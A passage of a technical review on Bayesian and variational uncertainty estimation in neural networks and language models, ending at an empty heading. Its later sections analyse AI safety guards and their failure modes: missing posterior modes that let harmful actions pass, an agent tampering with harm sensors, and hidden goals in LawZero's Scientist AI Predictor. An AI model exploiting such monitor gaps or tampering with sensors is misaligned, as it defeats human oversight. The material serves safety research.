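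They argue that the usual datasets are a weak test because fine-tuning adds little to what the model already knows. On one set of science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. On Winogrande, the Bayesian methods were better calibrated than ordinary adapters when there were few training examples, but the results of all the methods converged as the number grew.

Samplawski and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-weight model on questions about radiology images with added noise. At the highest noise level, ordinary adapters gave confident (low-entropy) predictions even when wrong, while BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

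The variational methods had a clearer advantage in active learning. The task was to match a plotted curve to its equation. Each method started with ten labelled examples and added ten at a time. BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB, MC dropout and ensembles all had a lower log loss than the single adapters, with or without temperature scaling. But each method selected its own training examples as well as making the test predictions, so the lower log loss could come from better selection, better predictions from the same amount of data, or both.

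Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should collect a validation set and use temperature scaling. They consider Bayesian adapters more useful when the base model contains little information about the subject and training data are scarce.

### Random routing and random activations

Some recent methods place the distribution over the model's internal decisions or activations instead of over its weights. Many large language models contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, for every token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025) argues that a wrong choice of experts in an early layer can cause errors in all later layers.

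*Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) replaces the router's fixed expert scores with a Gaussian distribution. A small added network takes the token's representation and outputs a correction to the scores. It also outputs a covariance matrix, so the scores of similar experts can be correlated. The router draws several sets of scores, applies a softmax to each, averages the results and picks the top experts. Training includes a KL penalty for moving the distribution away from a Gaussian centred on the original scores.

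The router averages before it picks, so the model makes only one prediction and there are no outputs from sampled networks to compare. The uncertainty signal is the total variance of the scores. The KL term applies to each token separately, as it did to each example in Haq's functional distribution networks, so more training data would not automatically narrow the distribution.

The method greatly improved calibration on OpenBookQA, where the ECE was:

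| Router | Granite, 3B | Qwen, 2.7B | DeepSeek, 16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.252 | 0.127 | 0.168 |
| Random choice with a fixed temperature | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.146 |
| MC dropout in the router | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.103 |
| Variational | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.054 |

Accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the ordinary router's. ECE fell by 94% on Granite but by 68% on DeepSeek, the largest of the three models. Li and Wicker's main comparison does not include temperature scaling of answers, which did so well against adapters and needs less computation. The fixed temperature in the table is a different method, which makes the choice of experts random.

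On Granite, the variance of the scores separated OpenBookQA from unfamiliar medical and legal questions with AUROCs of 0.844 and 0.834, compared with about 0.68 for the entropy of the ordinary router. On another set of school-level science questions, the AUROC was 0.609, no better than the ordinary router's 0.612. The variational router adds about 1.1% to the model's computation, far less than ten full passes would.

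*Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) makes activations random. Units in the feed-forward layers draw a hidden state from a Gaussian that depends on their input, and a KL term keeps this Gaussian close to a learned prior. In small models trained on about 20,000 writing prompts and stories, this lowered perplexity from 119.0 to 105.3 but raised expected calibration error from 0.035 to 0.051. The ordinary model began to overfit after three passes through the data while the variational one kept improving, so the noise may have acted mainly as regularisation.

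Ruffenach also reports a mutual information of 0.136 for the variational model and about zero for the ordinary one. Any network with random activations that affect its output has positive mutual information, so this result does not show that mutual information identifies gaps in what the model has learned. Two of the three layers had almost stopped using their random states, much like the hidden units that fall out of use in mean-field networks.

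### Likely text and true claims

Apart from Ruffenach's experiments and the refusal test with α-Rényi adapters, nearly all this evidence on language models comes from multiple-choice questions. The next token in these tests is a letter such as A or B, so its probability is also the model's confidence in that answer. In ordinary text, uncertainty about the next token can differ greatly from uncertainty about whether a claim is true.

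If a model asked for the capital of Australia begins half its replies with "Canberra" and half with "The capital is Canberra", the first token has an entropy of 0.69 nats, although every reply makes the same claim. Entropy can also be very low for most of a false sentence, because once a model has written that the capital is Sydney, grammar may make every remaining token in the sentence almost certain.

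Better inference over weights would not remove this difference, because a language model learns which text is likely. If nine in ten documents gave the same wrong date for an event, a model with unlimited data of this kind and the exact posterior would give that date a probability of about 0.9. All the sampled networks would agree, so there would be no epistemic uncertainty to warn the reader. With variational adapters, the original weights are also the same in every sample, so every sampled model will repeat a falsehood learned before fine-tuning unless the adapter affects it.

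For free text, comparing whole answers makes more sense. In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, which samples several answers from one model, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. This requires no distribution over weights, but answers from a single model cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Drawing several answers from each of several sampled adapters could separate the two, as mutual information does for class probabilities.

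Zhang and colleagues ran a partial test on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. They generated answers from several sampled versions of an 8-billion-weight model and used the share of exact matches as the confidence. The AUROC was 0.821 for DALorRA, 0.819 for BLoB and 0.807 for TFB, and the ECE was 0.052, 0.045 and 0.055 respectively. The test did not compare these methods with sampling several answers from one ordinary adapter, so it cannot show whether sampling the weights added anything to sampling the text. Exact matching also counts two wordings of the same answer as a disagreement.

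## Does disagreement between sampled networks measure what a model does not know?

Only in part, because sampled networks cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual estimates of epistemic uncertainty are therefore fundamentally incomplete. They list five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- Approximation error: no setting of the weights reproduces the true process.
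- Estimation bias: limited data and regularisation, including the choice of prior, pull predictions systematically away from the best available setting.
- Data uncertainty: a different training set from the same source would have given a different model.
- Procedural uncertainty: a different random start or order of the data would have given a different model.
- Distributional uncertainty: the new inputs come from a different source than the training data.

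All the sampled networks share approximation error and estimation bias, so these cause no disagreement. The members of a deep ensemble also share one training set, so their disagreement reflects only procedural uncertainty.

### Errors that look like noise

Shared errors do not simply vanish from the estimates. A regression network often outputs both a mean f̂ and a noise variance s, and training minimises (y − f̂)²/(2s) + ½ log s. If the true mean at some input is f and the true noise variance is σ², the best value of s is

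s = σ² + (f − f̂)²

The learned noise variance therefore includes the network's own squared error. Suppose f is 1, σ² is 0.01 and every sampled network predicts 0.5. Each network then learns a noise variance of 0.26. Because the networks agree, the standard split gives 26 times the true aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, even though a better model would remove almost all of the error.

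Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with a problem that has a single input:

y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise with variance x⁴

Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve oscillates more than seven times with very little noise. Beyond 0.4 the curve is simple, but the noise grows until its standard deviation reaches 1. A good method should estimate high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right. Regularisation kept a deep ensemble from learning the oscillations, and the ensemble estimated substantial noise and low epistemic uncertainty on the left. Going from 50 to 500 training points lowered the epistemic estimate but did not correct the noise estimate on the left.

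Variational inference had the same problem in a test that involved predicting the logarithm of New York taxi trip durations from about 12,000 training examples. Bayes by Backprop estimated a noise variance of 1.89, compared with 0.12 for networks trained on 1.2 million trips. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was only 0.0055. A deep ensemble trained on the same small dataset estimated the noise almost exactly right on average, so the variational network probably fitted the data badly. But it attributed nearly all of the resulting error to noise in the data.

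### How much of the variance is missing?

To measure the variance that an ensemble misses, Jiménez and colleagues generated 20 training sets for the one-input problem and trained ten networks on each. The variance among all 200 networks includes both data and procedural uncertainty. The ensemble's estimate was lower than this total but close to the procedural part. On the taxi data, the total was 0.0129, the procedural part 0.0096 and the ensemble's estimate 0.0083.

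They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty, but one of their own estimates is far too high. With 100 training points in the one-input problem, the average variance was 0.041 among the reference networks and 2.131 for HMC. HMC also greatly overestimated the noise, which suggests a poor fit.

A Bayesian could object that a posterior conditions on the observed training set, so it is not supposed to measure variation between hypothetical ones. An exact posterior can also account for bias. In the one-weight model from earlier, the posterior mean is y/2 and the posterior variance is always 0.5. If the true weight is w*, the posterior mean has a bias of −w*/2 and a variance of 0.25 over repeated observations, so its expected squared error is w*²/4 + 0.25. Averaged over true weights drawn from the N(0, 1) prior, this is 0.5, the same as the posterior variance.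 But if the true weight is 10, the expected squared error is 25.25 and the posterior variance is still 0.5. The spread of an exact posterior therefore accounts for bias only on average, and only if the prior is right. Even this is not guaranteed when the prior over millions of weights was chosen for convenience, or when q only approximates the posterior.

### Disagreement shrinks in larger networks

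Disagreement also depends on the size of the networks. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST digits and used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the others multiplied both widths by the same factor:

| Width | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, entropy of the average |
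|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

The widest networks disagreed with each other on images of clothing half as much as the narrowest ones did, although they had learned nothing about clothing. Accuracy on digits stayed between 98% and 99%.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network is already an implicit ensemble. If the probability a network gives to some class varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of nine networks varies with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so comparing such averages hides most of the disagreement among the individual networks. Kirsch confirmed this by dividing 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups and comparing the groups' averaged predictions. As the groups grew, their mutual information on images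 of house numbers fell sharply, and detection of those images slowly got worse. A wide layer may similarly average over many units, which would make separately trained wide networks give similar outputs.

If a single network already contains an ensemble, it should be possible to recover the diversity from inside it. Kirsch took one of the ×64 MNIST networks and trained ten masks, each keeping some rows and columns of its weight matrices, to differ from one another while keeping the loss low. The ten sub-networks had almost as much mutual information as an ensemble of ten separately trained networks of the same width. However, the entropy of their averaged prediction was worse at detecting clothing than the entropy of the original network. The disagreement is also weak evidence that the original network contained an ensemble, because training rewarded differences between the masks.

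Kirsch also split pretrained image classifiers by removing the step that averages over parts of the image. Disagreement between the predictions for these parts helped select the more accurate predictions in some ResNet models, but calibration was worse and the results were mixed. Such disagreement may show only that some parts of an image contain less of the object.

Kirsch says that these experiments do not prove the implicit-ensemble explanation. The exact posterior also need not collapse as the network gets wider. With suitably scaled priors, it approaches a Gaussian process, which stayed uncertain between clusters of data in experiments by Foong and colleagues.

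### Wider weights with narrower predictions

The spread of the weights and the spread of the predictions can even move in opposite directions. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) predicted properties of molecules with graph neural networks, which process a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. An ordinary network turned each molecule into 64 features, and a linear output layer trained with Bayes by Backprop used them to make a prediction. When the training data increased from 1% to 20% of the available examples, the average standard deviation of the output weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11, while predictive uncertainty fell. The same pattern appeared in five other molecular datasets.

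The variance of the prediction explains how this is possible. With independent weights and a negligible contribution from the bias, it is

Σ zᵢ²σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a feature and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its output weight. Suppose there are two features, both equal to 1, and both weights have a standard deviation of 0.05. The prediction then has a standard deviation of 0.071. If training changes the features to 1 and 0.1 and the standard deviations to 0.01 and 0.21, the average weight standard deviation rises to 0.11 but that of the prediction falls to 0.023. The network has learned to rely on the feature whose weight is well determined. The KL term can then widen the distribution of the other weight, as it does for unused hidden units in mean-field networks.

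Choi and colleagues found this shift towards low-variance weights in their networks. Penalties that disrupted it raised predictive uncertainty, but they also reduced accuracy and changed the features in other ways, so disrupting the shift may not be the only cause of the increase. Adding a reward for the shift to the loss lowered predictive uncertainty but hardly changed accuracy, calibration or the spread of the weights. A training term can therefore lower the reported uncertainty without any new data.

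The formula applies to any network with fixed features and independent output weights, so average weight spread is a poor guide to predictive uncertainty in all such networks. Whether weights usually widen with more data is a separate question. Choi and colleagues do not know whether the widening occurs when every weight is random, when q allows correlations, or when dropout or ensembles are used.

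### What would more data teach?

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that mutual information, often described as the uncertainty that more data would remove, is only an estimate of that quantity and can be a bad one. The true reduction depends on which data arrive and how the model learns from them, whereas mutual information relies on the model's own predictions of future data.

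For example, suppose we think a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The entropy of the next toss is 0.693 nats and the average entropy over the possible coins is 0.5, so the mutual information is 0.193. Unlimited data would remove all 0.693 nats if the coin has two heads and none if it is fair, so 0.193 is wrong for both of these coins, even though it is the correct average over our beliefs.

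Mutual information can still be useful. In their active-learning experiments, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing examples by mutual information worked better than choosing them by total entropy, even though total entropy tended to be closer to the long-run reduction in uncertainty. They suggest that mutual information better estimates how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, which matters more when choosing a single example.

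The two halves of the entropy decomposition can also be hard to tell apart in practice. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of 12 methods on ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.78 to 0.99, so both put the images in a similar order. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training set. Mucsányi and colleagues used disagreement among human labellers to estimate this part, and found it was at most 0.45.

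Two measures from different sources were less correlated. The distance-based Mahalanobis detector had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty. It was also the best at detecting mildly corrupted images, but it had been tuned on corruptions of exactly that strength, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger.

### Unfamiliar inputs with a confident label

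In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to any use of a classifier's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns which of the two labels fits better, so its uncertainty is about that choice. An aeroplane may receive a confident label because it happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs. A blurred photograph of a cat may leave the classifier uncertain because it is ambiguous, even though it is familiar.

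Representing epistemic uncertainty does not remove this mismatch. If the posterior concentrates on one function as the training data grow, disagreement disappears for every input, including aeroplanes, which are still just as unfamiliar.

Detectors that use internal activations have a related problem, because training may not preserve the differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis method to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the network had not learned features that separate dogs from cats. On ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information that an ordinary detector lacks. The classifier still could not fully separate the two groups in the harder datasets.

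### Can a biased estimate still rank inputs?

Many uses of uncertainty need only a ranking, such as sending the most uncertain 5% of cases to a person. An estimate that is ten times too small for every input still gives the right ranking. Kirsch's results support this defence. As the networks widened, mutual information fell by a factor of four on digits but only two on clothing, so the AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.848.

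The defence has limits. A threshold chosen for a narrow network would accept more of the unfamiliar images when applied to a wide one. In the same experiment, the entropy of the averaged prediction ranked images slightly better than mutual information at every width, so isolating the disagreement did not help. Shared errors can also make the ranking wrong, as in the one-input regression, where the ensemble had low epistemic uncertainty in the region it had failed to learn.

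### Testing estimates against a known answer

Detection and active learning test epistemic estimates only indirectly. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built regression problems in which the correct uncertainty is known. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outputs from functions drawn from a known prior, with known noise. Conditioning that prior on the training data gives a posterior over the true function, which serves as a reference independent of the method under test.

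They define total uncertainty as the expected loss of a model's actual prediction, averaged over the reference posterior. For squared error,

total uncertainty = noise variance + reference posterior variance + (prediction − reference posterior mean)²

The aleatoric part is the noise variance averaged over the reference posterior. The other two terms form the epistemic part, and the last of them captures bias. In the one-weight model with y = 2, the reference posterior is N(1, 0.5). If a model predicts 0.4 for a new input at x = 1, its aleatoric uncertainty is 1 and its epistemic uncertainty is 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.86, where 0.5 is the posterior variance and 0.36 is the squared bias, (1 − 0.4)². A method that reports only the spread of its own samples leaves out the bias term.

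Wizgall and colleagues combined the 13 datasets with three kinds of prior, four kinds of noise and two patterns of training data to make 312 tasks. For each of 17 methods, they measured the rank correlation between its estimates and the correct values. The correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Every method's epistemic estimate agreed better with the reference posterior variance alone than with the full epistemic uncertainty, which supports the claim that current methods miss bias.

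The framework also gives a fairer test of whether the two estimates are too strongly correlated. The correct noise variance and the reference posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation between the estimates was 0.07 too low for deep ensembles and 0.08 too high for MC dropout. Excess correlation was therefore a less severe problem than Mucsányi and colleagues had reported, although they studied classification and these tasks are all regression. A low correlation between the two estimates did not guarantee that either was accurate.

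The two best methods both used Gaussian processes. One, SNGP-Het, places an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network and constrains the network's layers so that different inputs keep different features. Adding the same constraint to four other methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features raised the rank correlation between their estimates and the correct values by 0.10 to 0.11. The constraint made no difference to ensembles or MC dropout, whose estimates come from disagreement between networks.

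A further experiment tested whether good epistemic estimates also detect unfamiliar inputs. The methods learned from chemical measurements of white wines and then had to pick out red ones. Most red wines lie far from the white ones, and on the full set the ranking of the methods closely matched their ranking in the main benchmark. Wizgall and colleagues then compared only red and white wines at similar distances from the training data:

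| Method | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched distances |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP-Het | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Distance from the training data | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on both kinds of wine | 0.997 | 0.954 |

With matched distances, the ensemble was the best of the 17 methods, even though SNGP-Het estimated epistemic uncertainty much better among white wines. Disagreement thus detected unusual combinations of measurements that distance missed, but it scored far below the 0.954 of a classifier that had seen red wines.

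The benchmark scores only rankings, so a method could do well with estimates on the wrong scale. It includes MC dropout and deep ensembles but not Bayes by Backprop or hypernetworks, so nobody has yet compared the epistemic estimates of the last two with the correct values on these tasks.

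## Can this uncertainty be relied on for decisions that affect safety?

This uncertainty can be relied on only as a reason for more caution. If sampled networks disagree about whether an action is safe, a system has good grounds to stop or ask a person. If they agree, the action may still be unsafe, because the agreement may come from too few samples, an approximate posterior q that omits a harmful possibility, or a mistake that all the networks share. Guarantees exist for exact posteriors, but variational inference over weights does not meet their conditions.

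### Thresholds for acting, asking and blocking

An uncertain system can decline to answer, ask a person or fall back on a safe default. Similarly, a guard on an AI agent can block any action whose estimated probability of harm is too high. In each case the right threshold depends on how serious the mistakes would be.

Suppose an action has a value of 1 and any harm it causes subtracts 1,000. If the probability of harm is p, the expected value of acting is 1 − 1,000p. Blocking the action has a value of 0, so the guard should block it when p exceeds 0.001.

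A system can also ask a person to review an action instead of taking or blocking it outright. Suppose a review subtracts 0.1 from the expected value, and the reviewer approves every harmless action and one in ten harmful ones. Asking then has an expected value of 0.9 − 100.9p. Acting is best when p is below about 0.0001, asking is best between 0.0001 and 0.009, and blocking is best above that.

These figures assume that blocking is harmless, which is false for a car that stops in a fast lane. If stopping has a 1% chance of causing the same harm, the value of stopping is −10, and acting is better when p is below 0.011.

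The usual tests of calibration are not nearly precise enough for such thresholds. The lowest expected calibration error (ECE) among the image classifiers in earlier sections was about 0.008, eight times the blocking threshold, and ECE is an average, so individual predictions can be further off. Checking small probabilities also takes a lot of data. Of 10,000 actions with a true risk of 0.001 each, ten will cause harm on average, but the count could easily be anywhere from 4 to 17 by chance.

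### A harmful hypothesis that no sample contains

Suppose 1% of the posterior mass belongs to networks that predict certain harm from an action, and the rest predict none. The average probability of harm is 0.01, ten times the threshold, so the guard should block the action. But if the guard samples 64 networks, the probability that none of them predicts harm is 0.99⁶⁴, or 53%. In that case, the guard estimates the probability of harm as zero and allows the action.

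When no sampled network predicts harm, it is still possible to calculate how large the harmful share could be. The last column gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

| Networks sampled | Chance that all miss a 1% share | Largest harmful share not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 45% |
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 64 | 53% | 4.6% |
| 299 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | Almost zero | 0.1% |

Common choices, such as an ensemble of five networks or ten samples of a language-model adapter, give little information about a risk of one in a thousand. Almost 3,000 networks must all predict safety to rule out a share of predictions of harm above that level.

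This calculation assumes that the samples come from the exact posterior. If q omits the harmful 1%, no number of samples will reveal it. The training objective does little to prevent this omission. If q matches the remaining 99% exactly, KL(q || posterior) is −log 0.99, so leaving out the harmful networks lowers the ELBO by only 0.01 nats. By comparison, covering all the equivalent orderings of 50 hidden units raised the ELBO by 148 nats without changing any prediction. The ELBO accounts for how much posterior mass q omits, but not for how much harm a decision could cause if the omitted networks are right.

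In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio treats missing modes as the most serious error in an approximate posterior, because sampling from a network does not reveal the hypotheses to which it wrongly gives almost no probability. Spurious modes only make a guard too cautious, and training can correct slightly wrong probabilities. Bengio suggests searching for hypotheses with a second, more exploratory model and making sure that the approximation at least includes theories people have already written down.

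### Bounding harm with a cautious hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask what a guard can guarantee if the correct hypothesis has little posterior probability. Their bound is the highest risk predicted by any hypothesis that is still plausible given the data. If the correct hypothesis is among these, the true risk is no higher than the bound, even if nobody knows which hypothesis is correct.

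The guard ranks hypotheses by posterior probability. It keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all more probable ones. It then blocks an action if any remaining hypothesis predicts too much harm. For example, suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and only the third predicts too much harm. With α = 0.02, the guard drops the third hypothesis and allows the action. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three and blocks the action.

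The guarantee requires choosing a failure probability δ and setting α below δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability of harm under any remaining hypothesis, however long the system runs.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior probability. If the data come from that hypothesis, this reciprocal does not increase on average as data arrive. A non-negative quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's posterior probability always stays above α. In that case, the true hypothesis always passes the test, because the total its posterior probability is compared with cannot exceed 1.

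This result allows the data to depend on one another and on the agent's earlier actions. A simpler version for independent data uses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. With enough data, that hypothesis's prediction is at least as high as the true probability of harm, but the theorem does not establish how much data is enough.

The guarantee makes the guard cautious. A prior that favours short descriptions might give a true hypothesis with a 100-bit description a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. With δ = 0.05, α must then be below 4 × 10⁻³², so the guard must consider almost any hypothesis that the data have not virtually ruled out, including odd ones such as "any action that people do not understand is harmful". Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could reduce it.

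### A test with the exact posterior

Bengio and colleagues tested their guards in a simulated game. In each round, an agent picks one of ten actions and receives a random reward, whose average depends on a hidden pattern of ten zeros and ones. A reward above a fixed limit causes an explosion that ends the game, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. There are 1,024 possible patterns, few enough to compute the exact posterior over them.

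With α close to 0, the guard rejected almost every action, so both explosions and rewards were rare. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guard that compares the average probability of harm under the posterior with the threshold.

Even a guard given the true pattern failed to protect the agent when it allowed a risk of up to 0.1 per action. If every action has a risk of 0.1, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 rounds is 93%. A threshold of 0.001 reduces this to 2.5%, but the chance rises to 63% over 1,000 actions. The threshold for a single action therefore has to depend on how many actions the system will perform.

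The experiment also shows why a good average record can mislead. For the larger values of α, the guard's estimate exceeded the true risk far more often than the theorem requires, but this record came from less dangerous actions, where errors matter less. When an action had a true risk of 0.5, guards with a large α usually underestimated it.

### Which conditions does variational inference fail to meet?

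The bound requires the true hypothesis to have positive prior probability. If each hypothesis is one setting of a network's weights, a Gaussian prior gives each one a probability of zero. Computers store weights with finite precision, so the number of settings is finite, but a million 16-bit weights have 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings. Many settings compute the same function, which raises that function's prior probability. Nobody knows by how much, so any usable α might still be far too large.

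The network architecture may also be unable to represent the true process. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. Those hypotheses may fit ordinary data well but underestimate the probability of a rare harm, so their predictions would not bound the true risk.

Variational inference also gives only an approximate posterior, q. The bound depends on hypotheses with very low posterior probability, which q can omit while barely lowering the ELBO. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem. They add that even with a good approximate posterior, finding the set of plausible hypotheses is much harder than estimating the posterior.

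The last requirement is a variable that represents harm. Suppose that under one hypothesis the variable means "harm occurred", and under another it means "the sensors recorded harm". While the sensors work, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guard would keep both and could block a first attempt to tamper with the sensors. If q covered only the second hypothesis, the guard would treat successful tampering as safe.

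### Scientist AI

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's design. Its core is a Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and outputs the probability that the statement is true. The Predictor is trained to match the statement's posterior probability, given a prior over causal models of the world and a fixed dataset.

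The Predictor uses Bayes' rule differently from variational inference over weights. It can have a single set of weights, and its uncertainty is in the probabilities it outputs, not in disagreement between sampled networks. Its hypotheses are statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. When someone makes a claim in writing, the dataset records only that the person wrote it. The claim itself becomes a separate, unobserved statement, and the Predictor assesses whether it is true.

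The condition that the truth has nonzero prior probability is more plausible here than for a single network architecture, because programs of unrestricted length can express any known scientific theory. Approximation remains a problem, since the accuracy claims hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation. For practical use, Bengio and colleagues propose a safety margin based on the Predictor's error. For example, if the error is at most 0.0005, a guard with a threshold of 0.001 should block any action whose estimated probability of harm is above 0.0005. If the error were 0.001 or more, no estimate would be low enough to allow an action.

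The Predictor can also answer indirectly, by averaging over a small set of possible explanations that another component proposes. This can improve consistency, but the set can again miss a mode. If an explanation with a probability of 1% predicts disaster and is not in the set, the average does not account for it.

When used as a guard, the Predictor estimates the risk of harm with and without releasing an answer. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a chosen limit. For small probabilities, this rule limits the ratio between the two risks. A limit of 0.71 allows the risk to double, whether from one in a million to two in a million or from 1% to 2%. If harm is assigned a loss of 1,000, the first increase adds 0.001 to the expected loss and the second adds 10, so the right limit depends on the background risk. Bengio and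 colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that cases where withholding it is risky need a separate analysis.

The training process never rewards the Predictor for what happens after its answers are released, so the Predictor should have no incentive to manipulate anyone. The paper's main safety theorem concerns hidden goals and bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar losses, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

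Bengio and colleagues expect the first number to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guard for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only a heuristic and that the theorem does not require independence. The heuristic is weak because one network assesses all 10,000 turns, so a single hypothesis missing from its approximation could lower its estimates for all of them at once.

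LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the safety case does not cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents built on the Predictor. Poor approximate inference produces honest mistakes. The research listed on LawZero's website includes no test of a trained Predictor. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guard for other AI systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that critics doubt the approach would be technically solid in practice. They also think it may arrive too late, given how fast the leading models advance and how much it costs to match them.

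*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), which does not come from LawZero, approximates a posterior over natural-language hypotheses with a finite weighted set. A language model makes predictions under each hypothesis, and their accuracy determines the likelihood. The prior is the language model's distribution over texts. The method can sample hypotheses from this prior but cannot calculate the prior probability of a given hypothesis, and the 2024 bound requires that probability for the true hypothesis. The method also gives no weight to hypotheses that the language model never writes down.

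### Do language models give consistent probabilities?

If a Predictor matched the posterior, its direct answers would agree with its averages over explanations. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current language models have this property without special training. The models received short records, such as a news source's track record, and answered related questions in separate conversations.

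Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a source being careful or careless, and gives a report a 0.9 probability of being true if the source is careful and 0.4 if the source is careless. These values imply a 0.65 probability that the report is true. If the model gives 0.75 when asked directly, the two answers differ by 0.48 in log-odds.

Potash knew the correct probability for every question, so the test could also show whether inconsistent answers were less accurate. All gaps and errors here are in log-odds, and the last column is out of 130 comparisons:

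| Model | Mean gap | Mean error | Error when gap is at most 0.1 | Error when gap is above 0.5 | Gaps above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 1.15 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 1.68 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 26 |
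| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 32 |

In every model, answers with large gaps were at least twice as inaccurate as consistent ones. A system could use the gap to decide which answers to send to a person, without knowing the correct answers. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a limit of 0.5 would send 19% of the comparisons to a person. Potash notes that part of the relationship is automatic, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

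Asking again does not always remove the inconsistency. When Potash worded the same questions in three different ways, GLM 5.3's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would help. Gemini 3.8 Flash's gaps tended to persist across wordings, so averaging would help less.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's mean error was about four times the mean gap between its direct and indirect answers, so the two often shared an error. The test used only questions whose correct probability was between 0.1 and 0.9, so it provides no evidence about the much smaller probabilities that matter for blocking dangerous actions.

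### Distributions over reward functions

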